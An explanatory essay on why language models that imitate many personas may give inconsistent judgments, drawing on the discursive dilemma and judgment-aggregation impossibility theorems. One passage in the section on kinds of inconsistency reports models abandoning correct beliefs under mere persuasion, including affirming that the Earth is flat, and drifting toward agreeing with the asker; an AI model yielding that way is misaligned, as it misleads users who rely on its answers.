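# Whether a language model that simulates many personas can hold consistent judgments

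## What is being asked about language models and their personas

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of writing by many authors to estimate what is likely to come next in a text. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because such a program answers in one voice, people tend to treat its answers as one point of view and expect them to be as consistent as a sensible person's.

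A model's answers to related questions do not always fit together. Suppose someone asks a model, in three separate conversations, whether raising the minimum wage causes some low-paid workers to lose their jobs, whether it reduces poverty, and whether it does both. The model answers yes, yes and no, which is a contradiction. Some economists accept both claims, some critics of minimum wages accept only the one about jobs, and some supporters accept only the one about poverty. Each of these people is consistent, but if the model has learned to write like all of them and gives the majority's answer to each question, it may well answer yes, yes and no.

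This outcome is called the discursive dilemma in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' views into one collective view. The field also has a theorem about how hard the dilemma is to avoid. The question is whether that theorem explains, or even predicts, inconsistency in language models.

### From many authors to one Assistant

Keeling and Street (2024) explain how a language model works in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), called its context, and estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. During training, an algorithm compares these estimates with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters to improve them.

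A program has to turn the model's probabilities into text. In sampling, it draws the next token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", it may draw "David" and then "Fincher". In greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. If "yes" has probability 0.7 and "no" 0.3, sampling returns "yes" about seven times in ten and greedy decoding returns it every time. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a greedy answer that stays the same on repetition is no evidence of commitment, because the procedure could not have produced anything else.

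When an answer is longer than one token, greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, can miss the most likely answer, because that answer may not start with the most likely first token. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the ratings that models wrote under greedy decoding with the average ratings implied by their probabilities. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.99, depending on the model and the question.

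To predict what many authors will write, a language model needs some understanding of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A model can continue the story plausibly only if it keeps track of what each character believes and wants. The paper calls such characters personas. A persona is a character or author, real or invented, whose judgments and manner a language model can reproduce.

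Training on raw text, or pre-training, produces a base model, which will continue a rant as readily as a textbook. In post-training, developers reward the replies they want in dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", so the model presents the Assistant persona by default. Researchers disagree about how literally to take the idea that a model simulates characters. Marks and colleagues think the other personas remain available and that the right context can bring them out.

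### Consistency and coherence

A proposition is the claim a sentence makes, which can be true or false. "Paris is in France" and "Paris liegt in Frankreich" express the same proposition. A set of propositions is logically consistent if all of them could be true together. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest violation, which is believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. In a subtler violation, any two of three propositions could be true together, but not all three. For example, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* (Betz and Richardson, 2022) reports that the older model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw.

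Belief also comes in degrees. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a proposition. A person almost certain that Paris is in France might have a credence of 0.99. Credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. For example, the credences in a proposition and its negation must sum to 1, and the credence in a conjunction can't be higher than the credence in either of its parts.

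*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim having support and 0.6 to it lacking support. Anyone with those probabilities should think it fair to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is supported, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so someone who buys both spends $1.30 to get $1.00 whatever happens.

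Coherent degrees of belief can still produce inconsistent yes-or-no beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the two using the Lockean thesis, according to which a person believes a proposition when its probability is high enough. In the earlier minimum wage example, suppose the threshold is one half and the probability is 0.4 that a minimum wage both eliminates jobs and reduces poverty, 0.3 that it only eliminates jobs and 0.3 that it only reduces poverty. Then "it eliminates jobs" gets 0.7, "it reduces poverty" gets 0.7 and the conjunction gets 0.4. These probabilities are coherent, but they yield the inconsistent verdicts yes, yes and no.

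Raising the threshold fixes this case but not the general problem. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Even someone with a threshold of 0.99 would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one will win.

### What counts as a model's judgment

A person who answers a question has usually made a judgment. With a language model, it is less clear what counts as its judgment. It could be a single answer, which is what a user sees, the most frequent answer when the same question is asked many times, or the probability the model assigns to "yes".

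Keeling and Street describe how researchers turn the last two into measures of confidence. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, they infer a confidence of about 95%. If it names him in 40 trials, Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, they infer about 40%, although Fincher is still the most frequent answer. Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is, which gives another estimate.

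Hofweber and colleagues make the probability reading exact. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting to a question ("yes", "yeah", "indeed") and of all the ways of dissenting, leave evasive replies aside, and define

credence in *p* = assent / (assent + dissent).

If assent has probability 0.56, dissent 0.24 and evasion the remaining 0.20, the model's credence is 0.56/0.80, or 0.7.

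For one-word answers, these readings are closely related. Over many samples, the share of "yes" answers approaches the probability of "yes", and the most frequent answer is the one that greedy decoding gives. The readings diverge when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the reasoning becomes part of the context and can change the probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, split a model's run into several branches after such reasoning and found that its apparent beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning.

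Even when a model gives one-word answers, it can be consistent in one sense of the word and inconsistent in another. In the table, the model gets each question in a separate conversation, and "no" counts as accepting the negation.

| Probability of "yes" | One sampled answer to each question | Most frequent answers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to *p*, 0.3 to not-*p* | contradictory 42% of the time | consistent | coherent |
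| 0.7 to *p*, 0.7 to *q*, 0.4 to "*p* and *q*" | contradictory 50% of the time | inconsistent | coherent |
| 0.9 to *p*, 0.3 to not-*p* | contradictory 34% of the time | consistent | incoherent |

The 42% in the top row is the chance of drawing two yeses (0.7 × 0.3) plus the chance of drawing two noes (0.3 × 0.7). Nothing is wrong with this model's probabilities, but a user who asks each question once will still get contradictory answers nearly half the time.

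How a model's judgments are measured also matters in practice. Li and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weights model, 480 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied to a text, and the other asked whether it did not. When judgments were measured by the probability of the first token, the model gave a statement and its negation probabilities that were both above one half or both below it in about 42% of cases, mostly both below. When the model had to write its probabilities out as numbers, this happened in 12% of cases.

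Smolin and Wilder look for belief across many outputs rather than in any single one. They gave a range of models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases, in three fields including screening for kidney disease, and tested whether one hidden number per case could account for all the responses. For the most capable models, it largely could. Predictions of held-back responses ranked the cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time.

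### Four things called inconsistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency for language models. Some studies vary the input, while others draw many outputs from one input. Sampling that often picks improbable words can make a model look less consistent than it is. The term "inconsistency" covers at least four different things.

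The most blatant inconsistency is a contradiction within one answer. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised and retracted that claim. Their best guess is that the model had two conflicting expectations of the Assistant, that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that it is competent at arithmetic.

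In the minimum wage example, the contradiction is between separate conversations. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, gave three small open models three prompts on the same moral scenario, all from the standpoint of one ethical theory, then translated the replies into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The prompts differed somewhat in emphasis, so the framing may have caused some of the contradictions.

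A model can also contradict itself when the same question is worded differently. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked whether cats are mammals, and then whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals. Across 350 such families of questions, GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of the families. Gu and Chen switched off random sampling for this model, so chance does not explain the inconsistency. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that negated questions can also nudge a model towards agreeing with whoever asks.

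Finally, a model can be inconsistent over time, within one long conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports large shifts in GPT-5's stated beliefs after debate and persuasion, while Claude 4 Sonnet was more prone to drift as it read and did research. In conversations that *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) selected for illustration, two older models first rejected and later affirmed that the Earth is flat. Good evidence is a reason to change one's mind, but these reversals are troubling because the models had met only pressure.

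### The argument

The suspicion that many consistent personas add up to an inconsistent model can now be put as an argument.

1. A language model is a mixture of personas, each of which has a weight, its share in the model's prediction in a given context.
2. Each persona's judgments are consistent.
3. The model's judgment on each proposition combines the personas' judgments on that proposition and on nothing else.
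4. Combining consistent judgments proposition by proposition cannot, in general, guarantee a consistent result.
5. Therefore, one should expect the model's judgments, taken as a whole, to be inconsistent.

The core of this argument comes from Betz and Richardson, who base the third premise on how models learn. A model that matches the patterns of its training text will presumably be confident in a sentence roughly in proportion to how often the texts present it as true, which amounts to a separate vote on each sentence. *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, DebateLab@KIT's summary of their work, compares the resulting views to hearsay because ordinary pre-training has no step in which the model critically revises what it has picked up. Betz and Richardson offered this as a partial explanation and left open how far it holds for large models trained on natural language.

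Every premise can be challenged, and so can the last step. A method that cannot guarantee consistency fails for some combinations of views, but it might fail rarely. Before expecting inconsistency, we need to know how often the personas in a real model disagree in the way that the minimum wage example requires.

A model's incoherence may also have other explanations. Hofweber and colleagues observe that the training text is incoherent, so a model that captures it well should be incoherent too. This explanation doesn't require a theorem about voting. Gu and Chen trace many of the failures they found to stacked negations. These failures look more like limited skill than conflicting opinions.

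A contradiction alone is therefore weak evidence for the argument, and some kinds are no evidence at all. Suppose that every persona accepts either a proposition or its negation, that the personas' weights stay the same across questions, and that the model goes with the weighted majority. The model can then never accept both a proposition and its negation, because they cannot both have more than half the weight, and it can reject both only if there is an exact tie. When Qwen3.8-27B rejects both a statement and its negation, majority voting among consistent personas does not explain it. The relevant pattern is an inconsistency among at least three connected propositions, such as the two claims about the minimum wage and their conjunction.

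## How consistent individuals reach an inconsistent majority verdict

### From courts to groups in general

Legal scholars were the first to study this pattern closely, in courts where several judges decide together. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, thought that a court is consistent if each of its judges is, but by consistency they meant only that a court attaches the same legal consequences to the same circumstances. If every judge votes the same way whenever a case recurs, the court will decide it the same way too.

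*Unpacking the Court* is less hopeful about coherence, meaning that a court's decisions follow from a unified set of principles. In one example, three judges with different theories of free speech vote on three laws, which ban misleading advertisements, leaflets in public places, and corporate campaigning in referendums. The first judge would uphold the bans on misleading advertisements and leaflets, the second would uphold none, and the third would uphold the bans on misleading advertisements and corporate campaigning. The majority upholds only the ban on misleading advertisements, a set of rulings that none of the three theories supports.

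In a later article, Kornhauser and Sager turned to appeals that raise two or more issues. The judges can vote on the outcome, or they can vote on each issue and combine the results, and the two methods sometimes lead to opposite decisions. List and Pettit borrow an example from them in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), in which three judges disagree about whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant breached it (*q*).

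| | Valid contract (*p*) | Breach (*q*) | Liable (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant goes free if the judges vote on liability, but has to pay if they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox and argued that neither method is always better. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) credits a similar, earlier example to Vacca, who published it in Italian in 1921.

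In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) argues that the problem can arise in any group that bases its conclusions on reasons, not only in legal settings. Suppose the three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. Each will vote for this only if they think the danger is serious and the protection would work. One worker doubts the danger, another doubts the protection, and the third doubts neither. Two of the three therefore think the danger is serious, and two think the protection would work, but two vote against paying for it.

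List and Pettit make the example starker by adding a third question, whether the workers can bear the loss of pay. If each of the three workers answers no to a different question, every question gets two yes votes, yet all three workers oppose the pay sacrifice.

Pettit called the problem a dilemma because a group that votes directly on the conclusion may contradict its own reasons, while one that derives the conclusion from its reasons may adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject.

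Mongin (2018) points out in *Judgment Aggregation* that the subject shifted slightly from the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma. The first is a conflict between two ways of voting, while the second is a contradiction among the propositions a group accepts. The discursive dilemma can arise without anyone deciding which propositions are the premises and which is the conclusion, and without the group voting on them all at once. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. If most members vote against the September cuts, the party's budget doesn't add up unless it is willing to borrow.

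### Why it takes three propositions

In the contract case, judges 1 and 2 accept *p*, and judges 1 and 3 accept *q*, so each proposition has a majority. Only judge 1 accepts both, so "*p* and *q*" gets one vote out of three and fails. The minimum wage example has the same form.

If every individual is consistent, majority voting never yields two propositions that contradict each other, such as *p* and not-*p*. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each contains more than half the group. That member accepts both propositions and is consistent, so the propositions can be true together.

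Three majorities, by contrast, need not have any member in common. In the contract case, no judge accepts all three of *p*, *q* and "not (*p* and *q*)", although two judges accept each one. The three propositions form a minimally inconsistent set, meaning that they cannot all be true together, but any two of them can. XLM-RoBERTa's three claims about Warsaw, Berlin and Paris form another such set.

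List reports the general result that majority voting can produce an inconsistency exactly when the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. The "only when" half follows from the overlap between majorities. If majority voting accepts an inconsistent set of propositions, we can remove propositions until the remainder is minimally inconsistent. The remainder can't be just two propositions, because any two majorities share a member and each member is consistent. It must therefore have at least three, leaving aside self-contradictory propositions.

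Consistent individuals can produce an inconsistent majority verdict on any minimally inconsistent set of at least three propositions, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one member is removed. Suppose the group splits into three equal parts, and each part rejects a different one of three propositions in the set while accepting all the others. Each part is consistent, but two thirds of the group supports each of the three propositions, and everyone supports any others in the set. The majority therefore accepts the whole inconsistent set.

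The same reasoning limits how large the majorities can be. Each consistent person rejects at least one proposition in the set, so with three propositions, average support is at most two thirds, and the three majorities cannot all be larger than that. With more propositions, all the majorities can exceed two thirds. The lottery with a thousand tickets is an extreme case. If a thousand people each expect a different ticket to win, they vote 999 to 1 for each ticket that it will lose, and they agree unanimously that one of the tickets will win.

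### List and Pettit's theorem

Majority voting is only one way of combining judgments. A group could instead require a two-thirds majority or give some members more votes. List and Pettit asked whether any other aggregation rule would keep the attractive features of majority voting and always give a consistent result. Their theorem concerns groups of two or more people and agendas that contain at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and their negations. It involves four conditions.

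- *Universal domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible profile in which each individual's judgment set is consistent and complete. A judgment set is complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either the proposition or its negation.
- *Collective rationality.* The resulting collective judgment set is also consistent and complete.
- *Anonymity.* If individuals swap their judgment sets with one another, the result stays the same.
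- *Systematicity.* The collective judgment on a proposition depends only on which individuals accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

Proposition-wise majority voting by an odd number of people meets all of these conditions except collective rationality. Many other rules also meet the anonymity and systematicity conditions, including those that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity, and even one under which the group accepts whatever a minority accepts. List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all four conditions.

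The proof first shows that if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. Systematicity means that the verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts it. Anonymity means that it doesn't matter who these people are, so the verdict depends only on how many there are.

Suppose first that the group has an even number of members, half of whom accept *p* and half not-*p*. Both propositions have the same number of supporters, so the group accepts either both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. Either way, the rule violates collective rationality.

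When the number of members, *n*, is odd, the group can consist of the three judges from the contract case and *n* − 3 others. Since *n* − 3 is even, the others can be split in half. One half accepts *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", and the other half rejects all three.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* | not (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
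| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Half of the others | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The other half | no | no | no | yes |
| Number of supporters | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 | (*n* − 1)/2 | (*n* + 1)/2 |

In a group of seven, for instance, *p*, *q* and "not (*p* and *q*)" each have four supporters. Because the numbers are equal, the group must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept not-*p*, not-*q* and "*p* and *q*", which is also a contradiction. So no rule can meet all four conditions, whether the group has an even or odd number of members.

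With an even number of individuals, the problem arises easily, because any rule that treats a proposition and its negation alike must accept both or neither when the vote is tied. List and Pettit stress that the theorem isn't just about ties. The case with an odd number of individuals supports this, because the inconsistency there comes entirely from the logical connection between the propositions.

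The proof gives only one profile of individual judgments for each group size that leads to an inconsistent majority verdict, so it does not show how often real groups reach one. It also assumes that every individual is consistent and complete, but this does not weaken the result. As List and Pettit observe, few real people meet this standard, but if even consistent and complete judgments can combine into an inconsistent verdict, allowing inconsistent or incomplete ones as well will not help.

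### Dropping anonymity

Of the four conditions, systematicity has attracted the most criticism. Its first part, independence, requires the verdict on a proposition to depend only on individual judgments about that proposition. Its second part, neutrality, requires the same standard for every proposition. List and Pettit themselves call systematicity demanding, and Mongin sees little in its favor except that many voting rules satisfy it. He thinks independence alone is easier to defend, because it prevents whoever sets the agenda from changing the verdict on one proposition by adding or removing others.

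Anonymity seems a reasonable requirement for a committee, but shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, and the personas in a language model would have different weights. Unequal votes do not get around the theorem. Pauly and van Hees showed in 2006 that, for the same agendas, dropping anonymity while keeping universal domain, collective rationality and systematicity leaves only dictatorships, under which the group's judgment set is always that of one particular individual.

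The reason is easiest to see if we add a further condition, monotonicity, which means that extra support for a proposition the group accepts never leads the group to reject it. The following argument simplifies one that List gives. Call any set of members a coalition, including the whole group and the empty set. A coalition is *winning* if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly the members of that coalition accept it. By systematicity, the same coalitions win on every proposition. Exactly one of any coalition and its complement wins, since otherwise the group would accept both a proposition and its negation, or neither. The whole group must win, because if the empty coalition won instead, monotonicity would make the whole group win as well.

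The overlap of any two winning coalitions, C and D, is also a winning coalition. Suppose the people in both accept *p* and *q*, those only in C accept *p* but not *q*, and everyone else accepts *q* but not *p*. The supporters of *p* are exactly the members of C, so the group accepts *p*. The supporters of *q* include everyone in D, so by monotonicity the group accepts *q*. To be consistent and complete, the group must then accept "*p* and *q*". Only the people in both C and D accept "*p* and *q*", so they form a winning coalition.

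We can repeat this step until we reach the overlap of all the winning coalitions. This overlap also wins, so it cannot be empty, and at least one person belongs to every winning coalition. Any coalition that includes this person must win, because its complement does not include them and so cannot win. The group therefore accepts a proposition exactly when this person does.

Majority voting in a group of three fails at the first step. Judges 1 and 2 form a winning coalition, and so do judges 1 and 3. Judge 1, the only member of both, would therefore have to win alone, but one judge is not a majority. Weighted voting fails in the same way unless one voter has more votes than all the others combined.

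### Which agendas cause trouble

Later theorems show exactly which agendas lead to dictatorship. List gives four of them, all assuming universal domain and collective rationality. The table also includes the two earlier results for comparison.

| Theorem | Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit, 2002 | contains *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" | systematicity, anonymity | none |
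| Pauly and van Hees, 2006 | contains *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" | systematicity | dictatorships |
| Nehring and Puppe, 2002 and 2010 | non-simple | systematicity, monotonicity | dictatorships |
| Dietrich and List, 2007 | non-simple, even-number-negatable | systematicity | dictatorships and inverse dictatorships |
| Nehring and Puppe, 2002 and 2010 | totally blocked | independence, monotonicity, unanimity preservation | dictatorships |
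| Dokow and Holzman, 2010 | totally blocked, even-number-negatable | independence, unanimity preservation | dictatorships |

Unanimity preservation means that the group adopts any judgment set that all individuals share. In an inverse dictatorship, the group always accepts the opposite of what one individual accepts. For groups of at least three people, the agenda conditions in the last four rows are exact, meaning that if an agenda fails them, some other kind of rule meets the remaining conditions.

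An agenda is non-simple if it contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. This property is what allows majority voting to produce an inconsistent verdict. Nehring and Puppe's first theorem shows that every systematic and monotonic rule other than a dictatorship has the same problem on such agendas.

An agenda is even-number-negatable if it contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its members. The contract case qualifies because negating *p* and *q* in the set {*p*, *q*, "not (*p* and *q*)"} gives a consistent description of a defendant who had no contract and breached nothing.

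Agendas that lack this property are rare, and they allow some strange rules. Suppose the propositions are *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*", and three people vote as the judges did on *p* and *q*. The first accepts all three propositions. The other two each accept just one of *p* and *q*, so they reject "*p* if and only if *q*". Majority voting gives an inconsistent result here too. Suppose instead that the group accepts a proposition when an odd number of people accept it. Then it rejects *p* and *q*, which have two supporters each, and accepts "*p* if and only if *q*", which has one. With an odd number of voters, this rule gives a consistent result for every profile on this agenda. It is also anonymous and systematic. Its drawback is that one more vote in favour of a proposition can defeat it, which monotonicity rules out.

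Total blockedness, which Mongin calls path-connectedness, concerns how closely the propositions on an agenda are logically connected. One proposition conditionally entails another if the two are linked by an entailment that also uses other propositions on the agenda, provided these do not by themselves rule out the first or entail the second. For example, "there was a valid contract" conditionally entails "there was no breach", because the entailment also needs "the defendant is not liable". An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other.

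In the contract case, the agenda is not totally blocked if the judges take the law for granted. We can get from "there was no valid contract" to "the defendant is not liable" and from there to "there was no breach", but no chain leads from a negative proposition to a positive one. The court can therefore use a rule that favours negative propositions, accepting *p*, *q* or "*p* and *q*" only if all the judges do, and otherwise accepting the negation. This rule is always consistent because all the judges accept "*p* and *q*" exactly when all of them accept *p* and all of them accept *q*. It is also anonymous and meets the independence condition. The only condition it fails is neutrality.

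Mongin shows that the agenda becomes totally blocked if the judges also vote on whether the law is as stated. Negative judgments can now entail a positive one: if there was no valid contract, and it is false that the defendant is liable if and only if there was a contract and a breach, then the defendant is liable. On this larger agenda, every rule that satisfies independence and preserves unanimity is a dictatorship. So the smallest examples of the dilemma depend on treating all propositions alike, but on more densely connected agendas, judging each proposition separately is enough to produce the dilemma. Giving up separate judgment or one of the other conditions allows several ways of restoring consistency, each with its own drawback.

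### The relation to Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory already had an impossibility theorem, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, half a century before List and Pettit's. It grew out of a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Suppose one voter prefers *x* to *y* to *z*, a second prefers *y* to *z* to *x*, and a third prefers *z* to *x* to *y*. Then two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Arrow showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more alternatives, dictatorships are the only rules that turn every combination of individual rankings into a collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and compare any two alternatives solely by how individuals compare those two.

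The two puzzles are the same if we treat preferring *x* to *y* as accepting the proposition that *x* is better than *y*. The propositions that *x* is better than *y*, *y* is better than *z*, and *z* is better than *x* then form a minimally inconsistent set, like the three claims about Warsaw, Berlin and Paris.

List and Pettit compared their theorem with Arrow's in a companion paper with the same main title, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), and concluded that neither theorem follows straightforwardly from the other. Their anonymity condition is stronger than Arrow's ban on dictators, and systematicity is stronger than his requirement about pairs of alternatives, which corresponds to independence alone. But Arrow's theorem needs a condition about unanimity, and theirs does not.

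The later theorems came closer to yielding Arrow's theorem, which follows from the last row of the table because an agenda of rankings over three or more alternatives is totally blocked and even-number-negatable. Mongin adds that this derivation covers only strict rankings. Theorists have needed less direct derivations to allow for voters who are indifferent between alternatives.

How far these results apply to a given group is a separate question. In 1982 Judge Frank Easterbrook argued from Arrow's theorem that courts with several judges are bound to be inconsistent. Kornhauser and Sager accepted the theorem but rejected its application to courts, arguing that a judge has to say which outcome is correct and that neither the judge nor the court needs to rank all the possible outcomes.

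### Numbers in place of yes and no

Many judgments are estimates, and combining people's estimates of a single quantity can give a very accurate result. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to an English fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Dietrich and List (2026) retell this story in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, then ask what happens when a group estimates several connected quantities.

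In their example, three experts forecast a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the first two multiplied together.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
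| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the median figures do not, because 106 thousand times 26 million is 2,756 billion and the median GDP is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages also gives the wrong GDP, 3,090 billion, which is about 74 billion more than the average of the experts' GDP forecasts.

Dietrich and List prove that this problem is general. No rule meets all six of their conditions when three or more quantities depend on one another in the way these do. Four of the conditions are universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and independence, which here means that the group's estimate of each quantity depends only on the individual estimates of that quantity. The other two replace the rest of systematicity. If the group splits into two camps, each with its own complete set of estimates, and one camp prevails, it must also prevail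 when the camps exchange estimates. And if someone adopts the group's estimates, the group's estimates must not change.

They regard independence and the last condition as the most open to doubt. Independence requires the group's forecast of GDP to ignore what the experts think about productivity and employment, even though those views seem relevant. They defend it on the grounds that a rule without independence gives people a reason to misreport their view on one question in order to sway the verdict on another. The last condition also excludes averaging. If half a group says 10 and the other half says 20, the average is 15, but if one person then moves from 10 to 15, the average rises above 15.

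Averaging does preserve additive connections. If the third quantity were the sum of the first two, the average estimates would always add up, though the medians might not. The axioms of probability are additive constraints of this kind, and List points out that a weighted average of coherent credences is itself coherent.

Dietrich and List also describe conditions under which inconsistency becomes unlikely as the group grows. Suppose that the individuals judge independently and are equally reliable, and that on every question each has a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. As the group grows, the chance that the median is exactly right on every question approaches certainty. Because the true values are consistent with one another, the chance of an inconsistent result approaches zero. For yes-or-no questions,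 the median is the majority verdict, and this is a version of Condorcet's jury theorem, the result that the majority verdict of a large group of fairly reliable voters is almost always right. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, although the result still holds if the individuals differ in reliability, as long as they are reliable enough on average.

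## In what sense a language model simulates many personas

The argument's first two premises are that a language model is a mixture of personas and that each persona is consistent. Both draw on a description of language models that spread in 2022, when people who had experimented at length with OpenAI's GPT-3 tried to say what kind of thing it was. GPT-3 would defend a position in one text and attack it equally well in the next. Some of these people began to call the model a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. They compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern pacifists and soldiers alike but don't hold the opinions of either.

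### Many authors in one network

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a small experiment to show how a network can learn to imitate several types of author from unlabeled text. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another, and the third believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles had a single author and listed ten propositions its author believed.

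Andreas trained a small language model on the articles, without author labels, and then sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas started the model in the average state for the first type, it wrote like that type 89% of the time. So the model had learned to keep to one type of author within an article, even though its articles contradicted one another.

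Andreas makes a more modest claim about real language models, that they sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next. One of his examples is a network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted this correctly for 92% of film reviews. Setting the unit to an extreme value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

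Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how models behave and take no position on whether characters have representations inside the network. They describe a chat program as playing a character or, more accurately, as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far.

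Shanahan and colleagues explain the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chat program asked to think of an object and keep it secret only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, the program names an object that fits, but it may name a different one if the user regenerates the reply. Shanahan and colleagues think a character is like the object, in that the conversation narrows down who is speaking but never settles it. They add that a program could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue, which models with a private reasoning stage can now do.

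### The mixture formula

The idea of a distribution over characters has an exact form. If each persona *k* has a weight *w*ₖ in the current context, then

P(next words | context) = Σₖ *w*ₖ × Pₖ(next words | context).

Each persona makes its own prediction, and the model's prediction is the average of these, weighted by how likely it is that this persona is the one writing. As the context grows, the weights change according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies each weight by the probability that the persona would have written the new text and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

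new *w*ₖ = *w*ₖ × Pₖ(new text | context) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ × Pⱼ(new text | context).

In the minimum wage example, suppose the model starts with a weight of 0.4 on economists who accept both claims, 0.3 on critics who accept only the claim about jobs, and 0.3 on supporters who accept only the claim about poverty. The writer then mentions having campaigned for higher minimum wages, which a supporter is twenty times as likely to have done as an economist or a critic.

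| Persona | Old weight | Chance of mentioning this | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Critic | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Supporter | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.90 |

Before the remark, the probability of "yes" to the question about jobs was 0.7, the combined weight of the economists and the critics. Afterwards it is about 0.1, because the remark changed the model's estimate of who is speaking without adding any information about labour markets.

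*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) uses the same formula, with an integral over possible authors in place of the sum, and describes base models as a "mixture of voices". Across seven model families and five collections of conversations, Kang found that base models captured human users' writing better than post-trained models did. Kang attributes this to post-training concentrating probability on a narrow range of speakers who act as helpful and safe assistants. If so, the first premise describes base models better than it describes the chat programs most people use.

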